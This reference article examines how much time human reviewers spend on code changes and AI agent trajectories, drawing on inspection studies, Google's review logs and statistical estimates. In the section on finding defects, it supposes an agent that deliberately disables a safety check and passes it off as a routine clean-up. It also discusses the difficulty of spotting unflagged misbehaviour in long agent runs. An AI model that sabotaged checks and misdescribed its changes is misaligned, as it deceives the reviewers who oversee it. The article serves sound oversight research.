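# How long human review of code changes and AI agent trajectories takes

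## What reviewing time is and how it is counted

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before it enters the project's shared code. Google reviews essentially every change this way. Some changes are now written by AI agents, programs that run a language model in a loop and let it use tools such as a command line. Each agent run also leaves a record of what the agent did. People can check the change, the record or both, and the time each check takes limits how much of the agents' work they can check. Published figures for "review time" range from seconds to days, partly because researchers and companies count different things.

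### A diff, a pull request and a trajectory

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and customers who spend exactly £50 complain that they still pay for it. The fault sits in one line of code, and a programmer replaces that line:

```
- if total > 50:
+ if total >= 50:
```

This is a diff, the set of lines added, removed or altered in one proposed code change. The minus sign marks the removed line and the plus sign marks the added one. The programmer then adds tests for orders just below, at and just above £50, which brings the diff to 30 lines. They write two sentences about the complaint and the fix, and ask a colleague to review the change. A pull request is a diff submitted for review with a description, before anyone merges it into the shared code.

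*Code Review Comprehension* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten experienced reviewers worked through 25 real changes from their own queues. In 23 of the 25 sessions, the reviewer first built context, mostly from the title and description but sometimes from the issue tracker or earlier discussion. In a fifth of the sessions, the reviewer also had to look up other pull requests. Reviewers then read small changes from top to bottom and jumped around in large ones. In four sessions, the reviewer also tested the change, for instance by running it locally. Reviewers wrote comments as they went. At the end, they requested changes in 11 sessions, left comments without a verdict in 9 and approved outright in 5.

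An agent given the same delivery complaint searches the code for the word "delivery" and opens a settings file that happens to contain the shop's database password. It then opens the pricing file, changes the line, writes the tests, runs them, fixes one that fails and reports that it has finished. The trajectory, which researchers also call a log or a transcript, is the full record of that run in order, including messages, tool calls, tool outputs and any visible reasoning. The diff at the end may match the programmer's 30 lines exactly, but only the trajectory shows that the agent opened the file with the password in it.

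Real trajectories can be very long. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to write a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The main agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, and the run generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The steps of a review are similar to those for 30 lines of code, though nobody reads a run this long in the same way. The reviewer learns what the task was, reads, opens the files the agent touched, perhaps reruns a command, writes down what looks wrong, and makes a decision.

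### Four quantities that go by similar names

Say the programmer asks for a review of the delivery fix at ten on Tuesday morning. The colleague opens it at 9:54 on Wednesday, reads for six minutes and approves it at ten.

| Quantity | What it counts | The delivery fix |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing time | Minutes a reviewer actively spends on one item, excluding waiting | 6 minutes |
| Elapsed time | Clock time from a review request, or a first review, to a decision, including waiting | 24 hours |
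| Hours per week | One person's total time on reviews | 4 hours, if the colleague handles 40 like it |
| Review rate | Amount read per hour | 300 lines per hour |

The elapsed time here is 240 times the reviewing time. Someone who mistook the 24 hours for labour would conclude that the fix took three working days.

Elapsed time is the easier of the two to collect, because every review tool records when a review was requested and when a decision was made. Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging*, found that earlier work called it "review delay", "review duration", "review interval", "review window" and "pull request latency", each with its own start and end point. In their data from two review tools, the median wait for a first response was four hours on one and five on the other. In a sample of replies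 that took longer than a working day, reviewers gave a reason for the delay in only 2% of cases. A reviewer who replied late may still have worked quickly once they started, but it's impossible to tell from the timestamps.

Measuring reviewing time requires a record of reviewers' activity. *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review* (Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2020) used logs from several developer tools at Google. Its measure, "active reviewing time", includes time spent viewing, commenting on and working on a change, as well as looking up documentation, but excludes in-person conversations. It is the total for all reviewers over all rounds of comments. This makes it suitable for calculating how much staff time a change takes, but it overstates how long any one person spent reviewing when two people shared the work.

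Meta (2022) tracks both elapsed time and time spent reviewing, under names that are easy to confuse. "Time In Review" is elapsed time, the sum of the periods in which a diff waits for a reviewer to act. "Eyeball Time" is the total time reviewers spend looking at the diff. The company wanted to shorten the wait without encouraging people to approve diffs unread, so it monitored Eyeball Time for drops. Counting approvals would not have revealed this problem, because a silent approval (one with no human-written comment) can follow ten minutes of careful reading or no reading at all.

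Laboratory studies can time reviews directly. In the experiment behind *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), the researchers recorded participants' screens and timed each review from the opening of the pull request to its completion, minus breaks. This is about as clean a measure of reviewing time as exists, though the setting is artificial. Recorded sessions can include more than reviewing. Those that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues recorded total 14 hours and 42 minutes, including follow-up interviews, and the reviewers explained themselves aloud as they worked. Dividing that total by 25 gives 35 minutes per review, but this is not a measure of reviewing time alone.

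Most figures for hours per week come from surveys. *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) reports that 84% of respondents spent up to five hours a week on code review. Five hours could be 50 reviews of six minutes or five reviews of an hour, so a weekly total can be converted to minutes per item only if the respondent also gives the number of items. The survey rightly had a separate question about how long code authors wait for a response.

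A review rate measured on one change does not reliably carry over to a change of another size, because part of reviewing time does not depend on length. This set-up time includes opening the item and recalling the code around it. If two of the colleague's six minutes went on set-up, the colleague read at 450 lines per hour. With the same set-up time and reading speed, the review rate for the two-line diff alone would be below 60 lines per hour. One reviewer whom Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed checks all changes to her project and moves through familiar code quickly, but she said that a completely new kind of change could take her an hour.

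### Minutes for what purpose?

Six minutes may be plenty or far too little for reviewing the delivery fix, depending on what the colleague was supposed to establish. People review agents' work for at least four purposes, which require very different amounts of reading.

*Approving a change* can be quick. A Google engineer who marks a change as looking good vouches that the code does what its author claims and that other people can understand it. The change may also need approval from the owner of that part of the codebase, who considers whether it belongs there and how hard it will be to maintain. The owner can rely on the first reviewer for the rest, so the two can spend different amounts of time on the same change without either being careless.

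*Finding ordinary defects* takes more time, because the reviewer has to ask of each line how it could go wrong. The change-decomposition experiment measured both the length of each whole review and the time until the participant wrote a comment that correctly identified each planted or existing defect. A reviewer might spot a wrong comparison sign in the second minute and read on until the sixth. The time taken to find one defect is no guide to the length of the review, since the reviewer cannot know at minute two that nothing else is wrong.

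When *locating the cause of a known failure*, such as a crash in the agent's tests, an investigator can work backwards from the failure and stop on reaching the cause. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, advise turning "why did the agent fail?" into searchable signals, such as the error message "command not found", and note that a few steps either side of the moment of interest can be more useful than the whole transcript. Narrower questions take even less time. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes a test in which eight people looked up specific facts in agent trajectories, such as how long the agent had spent on something or which files it had produced. The researchers gave them guidance on where to look and recorded the time in seconds per question. These lookup times would be badly wrong as estimates of the time needed to review a trajectory.

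*Looking for misbehaviour nobody has flagged* has no such stopping point. In the delivery example, someone investigating a failed test would have no reason to read the step where the agent opened the settings file, but someone checking for misuse of credentials has to find that step without knowing beforehand which one it is. Keyword searches can miss cases. In Dubois and colleagues' worked example, a search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few cases of agents refusing parts of a task, but reading by hand showed clear refusals that used none of those words. Pilditch and colleagues stress that in long runs the reviewer must also connect events that are far apart in the record. For example, the significance of a harmless-looking file access in step 40 may only become clear from step 400.

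A figure such as "ten minutes per trajectory" is close to meaningless without the purpose of the review, which readers need to know before they can plan with the figure or dispute it.

### Why the mean matters for staffing

Reviewing times are skewed because most reviews are short and a few are very long. If five reviews lasted 1, 2, 4, 8 and 45 minutes, the median, or middle value, would be 4 minutes. The mean, or total divided by the count, would be 60 ÷ 5 = 12 minutes, which is longer than four of the five reviews. The 90th percentile is the shortest time within which at least 90% of reviews finished. With only five reviews, that is the longest one, 45 minutes. These figures are similar to real ones from Google, where Egelman and colleagues found a median of 4 minutes and a 90th percentile of 48 minutes.

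The median describes the typical review better, but staffing should be based on the mean, because total work equals the number of reviews times the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. If reviews take a mean of 12 minutes and a median of 4, a team that faces 100 a day needs 100 × 12 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours, of reviewers' time. A manager who multiplied by the median would plan for 400 minutes, less than seven hours, and the queue would grow every day.

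Medians do not always add up across stages either, as Forsgren (2020) warns in *Finding balance between work and play*. For company projects on GitHub, the median elapsed time was 54 minutes to a first review, 12 minutes from the last review to the merge, and 96 minutes overall. Most of those pull requests had a single reviewer, so there was no gap between first and last review for the two stages to miss, yet the two stage medians sum to only 66 minutes.

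The median and mean can also differ widely for elapsed times. For the browser maker Mozilla, Kudrjavets and colleagues report a median of 14 hours until acceptance and a mean of 84. The mean is more easily distorted by errors in activity logs, however. If a reviewer leaves a change open overnight, a badly cleaned log can count those hours as reviewing time, which shifts the mean a lot and the median very little. The accuracy of a mean from activity logs therefore depends on the rule that decides when a reviewer counts as active.

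### Coverage and detection probability

Coverage is the share of the work that a person reviews, and it has to be stated with a unit, such as items or changed lines. Reviewing the four short items in the made-up set takes 15 of the 60 minutes and covers 80% of the items. If the remaining item holds 900 of the 1,000 changed lines, the same review covers only 10% of the lines. Coverage of trajectories can mislead in the same way. In the research run that Pilditch and colleagues describe, the sub-agents' work accounted for 89% of the tokens, so a reviewer who read only the main agent's output, even all of it, would have covered about 11% of them.

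Reviewers sometimes approve items they have not fully read. Besides full reviews, Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues saw reviewers check only certain aspects of a change, read only some sections of it, or form a superficial impression and trust the automated tests and the other reviewers for the rest. Automated pre-screening, in which a model marks or summarises parts of an item before a person reads it, makes counting harder still. If a person reads three marked steps out of 500, that can be counted as a review of the whole trajectory or of 0.6% of it.

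Detection probability is the chance that a reviewer notices a given problem in an item they review. It depends on the kind of problem and on how the reviewer reads. A reviewer who nearly always catches a wrong comparison sign may seldom catch a password that scrolls past in a tool output. A team that halves the time per item can review twice as many items, but if people notice less when they hurry, the lower detection probability offsets part of the gain from wider coverage. The questions for each of the four purposes are therefore how many minutes a proper check takes and what share of the agents' work people can review at that pace.

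## Reading speed and defects found in code inspection studies

How long a proper check takes depends on how fast people can read code and still notice its defects. The oldest evidence comes from code inspections, a formal type of review that Michael Fagan described in 1976. Reviewers read the code alone, then meet to go through it and log defects, which the code's author then repairs. Teams kept records of these sessions, so researchers could compare reading speed with the number of defects found.

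*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects some early results from code inspections. In Russell (1991), inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750. Basili and Perricone's figures fell from 1.6% at 50 lines an hour to 0.6% at 200. The usual advice was to inspect 100 to 200 lines an hour, for at most two hours.

Those percentages fall steeply as reading speed rises, but the number of errors found per hour changes much less. Multiplying the percentages by the speeds shows that Russell's inspectors found about 5.6 errors an hour at the slowest speed, 6.8 at the middle one and 6.0 at the fastest. At 750 lines an hour, they found roughly as many errors per hour as at the slowest speed, but in five times as much code. People may be able to notice only a limited number of errors in an hour, so they miss more when they skim. Or teams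 may have read simple, clean code faster because it had fewer errors to find. The error rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because they leave out the errors that inspectors missed.

### Programmers who reviewed their own code

Programmers learn the Personal Software Process (PSP) on a course in which they write ten small programs and log their time and every defect they find. They review their own designs and code before compiling and testing, which often reveal defects that the reviews missed. Researchers can therefore use the logs to estimate what share of the defects a review caught.

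Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two data sets from these courses, one of 371 programs and one of 246. Programmers who reviewed at 200 lines an hour or slower found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half in code reviews. Review rate still had a significant effect in models that controlled for developer ability and other parts of the process.

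Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, an earlier thesis on PSP data, gives a code-review model in full:

```
share of defects removed = b0 + b1 × programmer ability
                              + b2 × program size
                              + b3 × coding time
                              + b4 × review time
```

Ability means the average quality of the programmer's first three assignments, and both times are in hours per 1,000 lines. Estimates of b4 ranged from 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the programming language and whether Paulk excluded outliers. Slowing from 400 lines an hour to 200 raises review time from 2.5 to 5 hours per 1,000 lines, so the model predicts a gain of 5 to 10 percentage points. Paulk also compared the average share of defects removed in reviews above and below 200 lines an hour.

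| Type of review | Faster than 200 lines an hour | 200 lines an hour or slower |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 42–44% | 52–55% |
| Design review | 48–50% | 57–67% |

The gap for code reviews was statistically significant in all four versions of the data, and the gap for design reviews was significant in two. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), a later analysis of PSP courses, gives a similar overall figure for design, with programmers catching 53% of the defects from the design phase in their own design reviews.

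Even at the recommended speed, programmers missed close to half of the known defects in their code. Speed also explained little of the variation between reviews. Paulk's full model accounted for 8 to 10% of the variation in code reviews, and the split at 200 lines an hour for only about 2%. Many reviews caught either everything or nothing, which tends to happen when a program has only a few defects. Paulk found no speed at which performance clearly changed, so the 200-line limit is better treated as a convention than as a threshold.

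Slower reviewers may be more careful people who would find more defects at any speed. The ability score partly controls for this. So do the mixed models that Kemerer and Paulk used alongside ordinary regression, because such models can give each programmer a separate baseline. Neither controls for differences from one program to the next. A programmer who suspects a mistake in a particular program will read it more slowly and is also more likely to find one.

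A more basic limit is that these programmers were reading their own code. They knew what it was supposed to do, so they needed little set-up time, but they could also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the defect. Someone who checks a colleague's or an agent's diff starts without that knowledge or that misunderstanding. PSP code reviews also come before the first compile, so some of the defects were slips that a compiler would have caught.

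This relation did not appear in the one mature industrial project that Paulk examined. Its team had maintained a high-reliability system for years and was supposed to inspect no more than 250 lines an hour. In 162 code inspections, those above the limit removed an average of 72% of defects and those within it 61%. The difference was the opposite of what was expected, but it was not statistically significant. Paulk suggests that the project had so many overlapping quality controls that a weakness in one hardly mattered.

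### Extra reviewers at Lucent

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) tested whether adding reviewers helps a team find more defects. It covered 88 inspections over 18 months on a live project at the telecoms company Lucent, where developers were writing a compiler for a telephone switching system. For each unit of code, about 300 lines on average, the researchers randomly chose the number of reviewers per team (one, two or four) and the number of teams (one or two). With two teams, they also randomly chose whether the code's author had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team began. They drew the reviewers at random too, mostly from 11 experienced developers. This randomization made it unlikely that careful reviewers or easy code would be concentrated in one arrangement.

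The median effort was 22 person-hours per 1,000 lines, not counting comment lines. This is the total active time the author and all reviewers spent on preparation and meetings, or about 6.6 person-hours for a 300-line unit. The median elapsed time from the request to the end of the meeting was 10.5 working days. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of slides on the same line of research, gives a figure of about 20 person-hours for an ordinary inspection of 300 to 350 lines. Ordinary inspections at Lucent could involve four or more people.

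Two reviewers found more defects than one, but four reviewers found no more defects than two and took significantly more hours. Adding a second team increased the number of defects found only when each team had one reviewer, and two one-person teams found no more defects than one team of two.

The third and fourth reviewers added nothing, which is odd because people reading the same code seldom reported the same defects. The median overlap between reviewers was zero. Porter and colleagues suspect that larger meetings dismissed some real defects, since teams of four rejected a larger share of the issues their members brought. The comparison is also small, with 26 inspections by single teams of two and 13 by teams of four. Its result fits poorly with Weller's analysis of more than 6,000 inspections. As *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) summarises that analysis, four-person teams had error counts 29%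 to 108% higher than three-person teams, depending on reading speed. The evidence for adding a second reviewer is therefore much stronger than the evidence against adding a fourth.

The researchers did not assign reading speeds, and Lucent's reviewers generally kept to a norm of 300 lines and at most two hours of preparation, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if some of them had read twice as fast. In the statistical model on the slides, the particular code and reviewers explain about 50% of the variation in defects found, while the number and arrangement of reviewers explain about 2%.

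Reviewers at Lucent spent much of their time on matters other than defects. Only 13% of the issues they noted during preparation were true defects, meaning violations of the requirements or design, or inefficiencies. After the meetings, 18% of the recorded issues were true defects, 60% led to changes in readability or coding style, and 22% led to no change. Counting the style changes as defects would have more than quadrupled the total, so any comparison of "defects per hour" between studies has to account for what each study counted as a defect.

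### The limits from Cisco

A well-known set of limits comes from a study, completed in 2006, of a conferencing product at Cisco Systems. SmartBear ran the study, and the developers used Code Collaborator, a review tool that SmartBear sold. SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that 50 developers performed 2,500 reviews over ten months without meetings, print-outs or stopwatches. The tool logged the person-hours automatically, so, as with any company activity log, it is unclear how many of the logged minutes were spent actively reviewing.

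*The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear's summary of the results on AgileConnection, recommends reviewing no more than 200 lines at once, and never more than 400. It also recommends a top speed of 400 to 500 lines an hour and sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. SmartBear says a reviewer who covers more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

*Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, developer Mike Conley's critical blog post on the full chapter, explains that SmartBear did not fully trust the defects logged in the tool, so it drew a random sample of 300 reviews and counted defects from the discussions. A defect meant any code change that would not have happened without the review. SmartBear found none in 61% of the sampled reviews. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per 1,000 lines than average.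 Above 450 lines an hour, they found fewer than average in 87% of cases.

Part of that pattern could arise because reading speed and defect density are both calculated from the number of lines, so a longer change raises the speed and lowers the density if review time and defects found stay the same. Suppose two people each review for half an hour and find three defects, one in a 100-line change and the other in a 400-line change. The first reads 200 lines an hour and finds 30 defects per 1,000 lines, while the second reads 800 lines an hour and finds 7.5. The slower reviewer appears four times as effective, though both may have found every defect. The PSP studies avoid this problem because they measure the share of known defects that the review caught.

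Conley also reports that Cisco's reviewers found defects at a fairly constant rate, about 15 an hour, whatever the size of the change. He finds this hard to believe, since the rate ought to depend on the quality of the code and the experience of the reviewer. Russell's much older figures also show a flat hourly rate, though Cisco's rate is probably inflated by its broader definition of a defect.

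Conley found that the size of a change did not explain how fast people read it. Reviewers took very different amounts of time over the same code, and the few who showed a clear link between size and speed tended to be novices. A review rate may give a reasonable average over hundreds of reviews but still be badly wrong for a single review.

The one-hour limit on review sessions is less well supported than its popularity suggests. The AgileConnection article first derives it by dividing a recommended maximum of 400 lines per review by a recommended maximum speed of 400 lines an hour. This calculation adds no information about tiredness, and because the speed is a maximum, a reviewer who reads 400 lines more slowly, as SmartBear advises, needs more than an hour. The article adds that SmartBear's own data and other studies support the limit, and Conley reports a marked drop in effectiveness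 after about an hour. Since long reviews tend to be reviews of large changes, the effects of tiredness and size are hard to separate in such data.

In NASA's records, by contrast, inspectors found more defects in longer meetings. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, collected data on 2,529 inspections of requirements, designs, code and other documents. Inspectors found an average of 23.6 defects in meetings longer than two hours, against 7.1 in shorter ones. Only 36 meetings were in the longer group, though, and teams may have split some of them over several days. The longer meetings may also have covered more material. A limit of 60 to 90 minutes is still a sensible precaution, but it isn't a measured threshold.

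Another Cisco result shows that a low defect count is hard to interpret. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the change to explain it to the reviewer, and these reviews found very few defects. After reading a sample, SmartBear concluded that authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. Conley thinks the explanations more likely made reviewers passive. The same doubt applies to any change that comes with a fluent explanation, including one from an agent.

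### Lines per hour turned into minutes

Reading time is the number of lines divided by the review rate, so a 41-line diff takes about 12 minutes at 200 lines an hour. In practice, inspectors often read much faster. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) reports about 630 lines an hour in the inspection of one software tool, and 550 and 685 in two earlier rounds. The line counts include blank lines and comments, and the inspectors had checklists that directed them to certain parts of the code, so they could pass quickly over the rest.

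| Review rate | Source of the rate | 41-line diff | 400-line diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 lines an hour | Lucent's norm, with all of the two hours used | 16 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 200 lines an hour | PSP recommendation | 12 minutes | 2 hours |
| 400 lines an hour | Lower end of SmartBear's speed limit | 6 minutes | 1 hour |
| 630 lines an hour | Observed, with checklists | 4 minutes | 38 minutes |

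These are estimates of one person's active reading time. At 200 lines an hour, the 400-line diff takes two hours, which exceeds the 60-to-90-minute session limit. Someone who keeps to both limits can review 200 to 300 lines in one session and needs another for the rest. The colleague reviewed the delivery fix at 300 lines an hour, which was within SmartBear's limit but faster than the PSP recommends. At the PSP speed, the 30-line fix would have taken nine minutes.

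The conversion is least reliable for small diffs. PSP programmers had just written the code they were reviewing, and Lucent's inspectors read whole units, whereas someone reviewing another person's 41-line diff can need a lot of set-up time. SmartBear's advice allows for this by setting a minimum of five minutes, even for a single changed line. Total review time also rises with the number of people. At Lucent's median of 22 person-hours per 1,000 lines, the 41-line diff would take 54 person-minutes and the 400-line diff almost nine person-hours.

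### Would the same reviewer find more by slowing down?

Reviewers at Cisco and in the PSP courses largely set their own pace, so these data don't establish that giving reviewers more time causes them to find more defects. Finding many defects can itself slow a review, because the reviewer spends time writing them up. The relationship between speed and defects found also changed over time in the NASA data, which cover documents as well as code. In inspections before 1995, teams that kept to the recommended number of pages an hour found an average of 15.6 defects, against 7.4 for other teams. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, and Shull and Seaman found no significant difference. Over the whole period, teams within the recommended range found more defects per page but fewer per person-hour.

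Experiments that put people under time pressure give better evidence on cause, though they study tasks similar to code review rather than code review itself. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review, describes two by Mäntylä and colleagues, one on reviewing requirements and developing test cases and the other on manual software testing. In the testing experiment, people under time pressure found fewer defects in total but more per hour, and the results on requirements and test cases fit the same pattern. The testing researchers calculated that several hurried testers working separately could find 71% more defects for the same effort, though duplicate reports would need sorting out. If code review works the same way, a reviewer who slows down finds more defects, but each extra minute adds fewer than the one before.

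Recent eye-tracking studies measure attention more closely than timing alone can, but they vary factors other than reading speed. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) examines how developers review code labeled as written by a language model. Its measures include how long the eyes rest on a piece of code and how far they jump between stops, with shorter jumps indicating closer inspection. The finding in its title is that reviewers took more time without more scrutiny, so a longer review does not always mean closer reading. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) tracked the eyes of 37 participants to study how urgency and reputation affect trust in a patch.

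*Does Order Matter?* (2026) examines whether a file's position in a change affects how likely reviewers are to notice its defects. It cites earlier findings that reviewers pay less attention to the later parts of a change and do worse on larger pull requests. An average reading speed doesn't show this drop in attention. Someone who reads the first half of a diff at 200 lines an hour and the second half at 800 averages 320, which looks acceptable.

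Most of the defects in all these studies were accidents, and many were not faults in the ordinary sense. *Does Order Matter?* cites research by Siy and a colleague in which 75% of the defects found in code review made the program harder to change later but did not break it. An agent that disabled a safety check on purpose could describe the change as a routine clean-up, so the PSP's 52 to 55% can't be used to estimate how likely a reviewer reading 200 lines an hour is to catch such a change.

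## Minutes per code change in company activity logs

Inspection studies give reading speeds, which have to be converted into minutes. Company activity logs measure review time more directly because they cover ordinary reviews as they happen. The fullest published figures come from Google, where reviewers spent four minutes or less on half of all changes. What counts toward those four minutes depends on how Google converts clicks into time.

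### How clicks become minutes

An activity log is a list of moments, such as a click at 9:54 and another at 9:58. To turn it into minutes, someone has to decide which of the gaps were work. Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs*, describe Google's system for doing this, called InSession. It collects events from more than 100 tools, including those for reviewing code, searching it and reading documentation. It ignores events that nobody actively triggered, such as scheduled jobs, and processes the rest in four steps:

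1. Separate the events by person and sort each person's events by time.
2. Group the events that belong to the same change. Events in the review tool carry the change's identifier. A code search carries none, so it joins the change that the person was working on around that time.
3. Start a new session when the day ends, when the person switches to another task, or when more than ten minutes pass between events.
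4. Measure each session from its first event to its last. Reviewing time is the sum of the sessions in which an assigned reviewer used the review tool before the change was merged.

Suppose the colleague who reviews the delivery fix opens it at 9:54, looks up the pricing function at 9:56, opens the test file at 9:58 and approves the fix at 10:00. These events form one six-minute session. If the phone rings at 9:58 and the call delays the approval until 10:07, the nine-minute call counts as reviewing and the session lasts 13 minutes. If the call delays the approval until 10:09, the gap is too long and the first session ends at 9:58. The approval becomes a separate session of zero length because it is a single click, so the total recorded time is four minutes.

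The ten-minute rule can also leave out real work. If a reviewer studies a difficult function for 11 minutes without touching the mouse, that time isn't counted. Measured review time also depends on which events are logged. When Google began logging when engineers switched to or away from the review tool, measured review time rose by about two hours per engineer per week. That is a large correction compared with the 3.2 hours a week that *Learning to Boost the Efficiency of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites from a case study at Google.

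Jaspan and colleagues checked the sessions against diaries in which 25 Google engineers each recorded one working day. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement was 0.81 for reviewing, 0.84 for email and 0.69 for coding. The score for reviewing can be high even if the log misses reviewing time, because for most of the day both records will agree that the engineer was not reviewing. The usual formula for the score is twice the share of time on which the two records agree, minus one. If someone reviewed for 40 minutes of an eight-hour day and the log missed all of it, the records would still agree on 92% of the day, for a score of 0.83. The researchers also went through the 13 worst-matching diaries with the people who wrote them, alongside a chart of the log data, and recalculated the scores after any corrections. The diary comparison makes it unlikely that the log adds much reviewing that never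 happened, but it is weak evidence that the minutes for any one change are right.

Mismatches arose when engineers used tools that InSession did not cover, held unscheduled meetings, did two things at once or forgot to fill in the diary. Google kept the ten-minute rule in later years. The slides of a 2024 conference talk, DPE's *Measuring Developer Productivity*, include the rule and also list tools for running experiments and training machine-learning models among the known gaps.

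### Meta's and SmartBear's counters

SmartBear's review tool, now called Collaborator, uses a shorter inactivity limit. According to *Metrics*, a help page for the product, the server checks for activity every 15 seconds and adds to the reviewer's time if it has detected any within a set interval, normally 60 seconds. It stops adding time after five minutes without an action. For the reviewer who sat still for 11 minutes, SmartBear would therefore count about five minutes and Google would count none.

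SmartBear developed its method at a customer's site, where reviewers timed themselves with stopwatches while the server logged their page visits. The company puts the error at around 15%. It also reports that people constantly forgot to start or stop their watches and then made up times, and concludes that the automatic count is more accurate than the stopwatches. But if the stopwatch times were that unreliable, they can't establish an error of 15%.

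Meta has not explained in its post on Eyeball Time how it decides that someone is looking at a diff.

| | Google's sessions | Meta's Eyeball Time | SmartBear's counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it counts | Review tool, plus related code searches and documentation | Review tool | Review tool |
| Idle limit | 10 minutes | Not given | 5 minutes |
| Published check | 25 one-day diaries | None given | Stopwatches at one site |

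All three methods miss time spent discussing a change at someone's desk or thinking about whether it is safe while on a walk. Google's also leaves out people who read a change without being assigned to review it. Each method can also count minutes when the change was on the screen but the reviewer wasn't paying attention. The labels are somewhat confusing too, because SmartBear uses "Time in Review" for active time and Meta uses it for waiting time.

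These errors matter less when a company compares two groups measured in the same way. For example, Jaspan and colleagues analysed about 105,000 reviews of C++ code and found that reviewing time was 4.5% lower once the code's author had earned a certificate in the language. If the log misses a fifth of reviewing time both before and after certification, the 4.5% figure is still right, but an estimate of minutes per change would be a fifth too low.

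### Google's reviewing-time distribution

Egelman and colleagues measured active reviewing time from the same kind of session data. The median change took 4 minutes, with 10% of changes taking 14 seconds or less and 10% taking 48 minutes or more. These totals cover every reviewer and every round, and the median change went through three batches of comments, so a single sitting was often much shorter than 4 minutes.

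Most of the changes were small. Over a three-month period, 36% had fewer than 10 changed lines, another 26% had 10 to 49, and only 13% had 250 or more. The median change was therefore between 10 and 49 lines long. If a change of that size took the median review time, reviewers covered between 150 and 735 lines an hour, which is anywhere from slower than the PSP recommends to well above SmartBear's limit. This is only a rough comparison with the inspection studies, because the change with the median review time may not be of median size.

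Nobody can read much code in a total of 14 seconds. Some of these changes were probably trivial, such as a corrected spelling or a new version number. For others, the reviewer may have read without any logged activity for longer than the idle limit, or discussed the change with its author in person before approving it. These cases look the same in the log as approvals of unread code.

Some of the longest reviews also involved disputes or useful teaching, not just careful reading. The researchers collected the figures to identify reviews that had turned into disputes, and they used a review time of 48 minutes as one of three warning signs. The others were a long time spent by the author and at least nine batches of comments. Among authors whose changes showed all three signs, 27% reported frustration, compared with 1% of authors whose changes showed none. A team reviewing an agent's code may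 spend less time on disputes and teaching, but it could spend that time on other things, such as working out why the agent made a change.

The paper dates from 2020, before AI agents wrote many code changes. Google's reviewers were mostly reading code by colleagues, whom they could question and whose habits they might know. The four-minute median comes from those conditions, and the data don't show whether reviewers would be quicker or slower with an agent's diff of the same length.

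### Estimating the mean

Staffing depends on the mean time per change, but Egelman and colleagues give only percentiles. If the longest 10% of reviews took at least 48 minutes each, the next 40% at least 4 minutes, and the 40% below that at least 14 seconds, the mean must be at least 6.5 minutes. The percentiles don't set a maximum for the mean, because they don't limit how long the longest reviews lasted.

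Going further requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. A lognormal curve is a common choice for times that cannot fall below zero and occasionally run very long. It describes quantities whose logarithms follow a bell curve, and two percentiles are enough to fix it. The spread, σ (sigma), follows from the ratio between the 90th percentile and the median:

```
90th percentile:  4 × e^(1.28σ) = 48,  so σ = ln(12) / 1.28 ≈ 1.94
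mean:             4 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 4 × 6.55 ≈ 26 minutes
```

The 1.28 comes from the bell curve, in which 90% of cases fall below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the middle. The resulting mean of about 26 minutes is this reference's estimate, not a figure Google has published.

The estimate depends heavily on the longest reviews. On this curve, the top tenth of changes takes up about three-quarters of all reviewing time, and the fewer than 1% that take longer than eight hours account for 30%. Cutting the curve off at eight hours lowers the mean to about 18 minutes. It is unclear which version is right. The log adds up the time of several reviewers over several days, so a difficult change could legitimately pass eight hours, but errors in the log could also produce such a total. A range of 18 to 26 minutes is reasonable for planning, although it rests on a curve drawn through two points.

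### A test on authors' time

Google has published similar percentiles for authors, and also an average that can be used to test the method. The figures are for "active shepherding time", which is the time an author spends answering comments and revising a change between requesting the review and merging. Egelman and colleagues report a median of 13 minutes and a 90th percentile of 112. A lognormal curve through those two points has a σ of about 1.68 and a mean of about 53 minutes.

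*Resolving code review comments with ML* (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023), an article on Google's research site, reports an average of about 60 minutes. The curve is within about 12% of that average.

| | Reviewers, from logs | Reviewers, on the curve | Authors, from logs | Authors, on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 14 seconds | 20 seconds | 2 seconds | 91 seconds |
| Median | 4 minutes | 4 minutes (fitted) | 13 minutes | 13 minutes (fitted) |
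| 90th percentile | 48 minutes | 48 minutes (fitted) | 112 minutes | 112 minutes (fitted) |
| Mean | Not published | 26 minutes | About 60 minutes | 53 minutes |

The curve fits the lower tail badly, especially for authors, where it predicts a 10th percentile of a minute and a half but the logged value is two seconds. This is probably because changes that attract no comments cluster near zero, which a smooth curve does not allow for. Frömmgen and Kharatyan report that an author's work grows almost in proportion to the number of comments, so a change without any needs little more than a click to merge.

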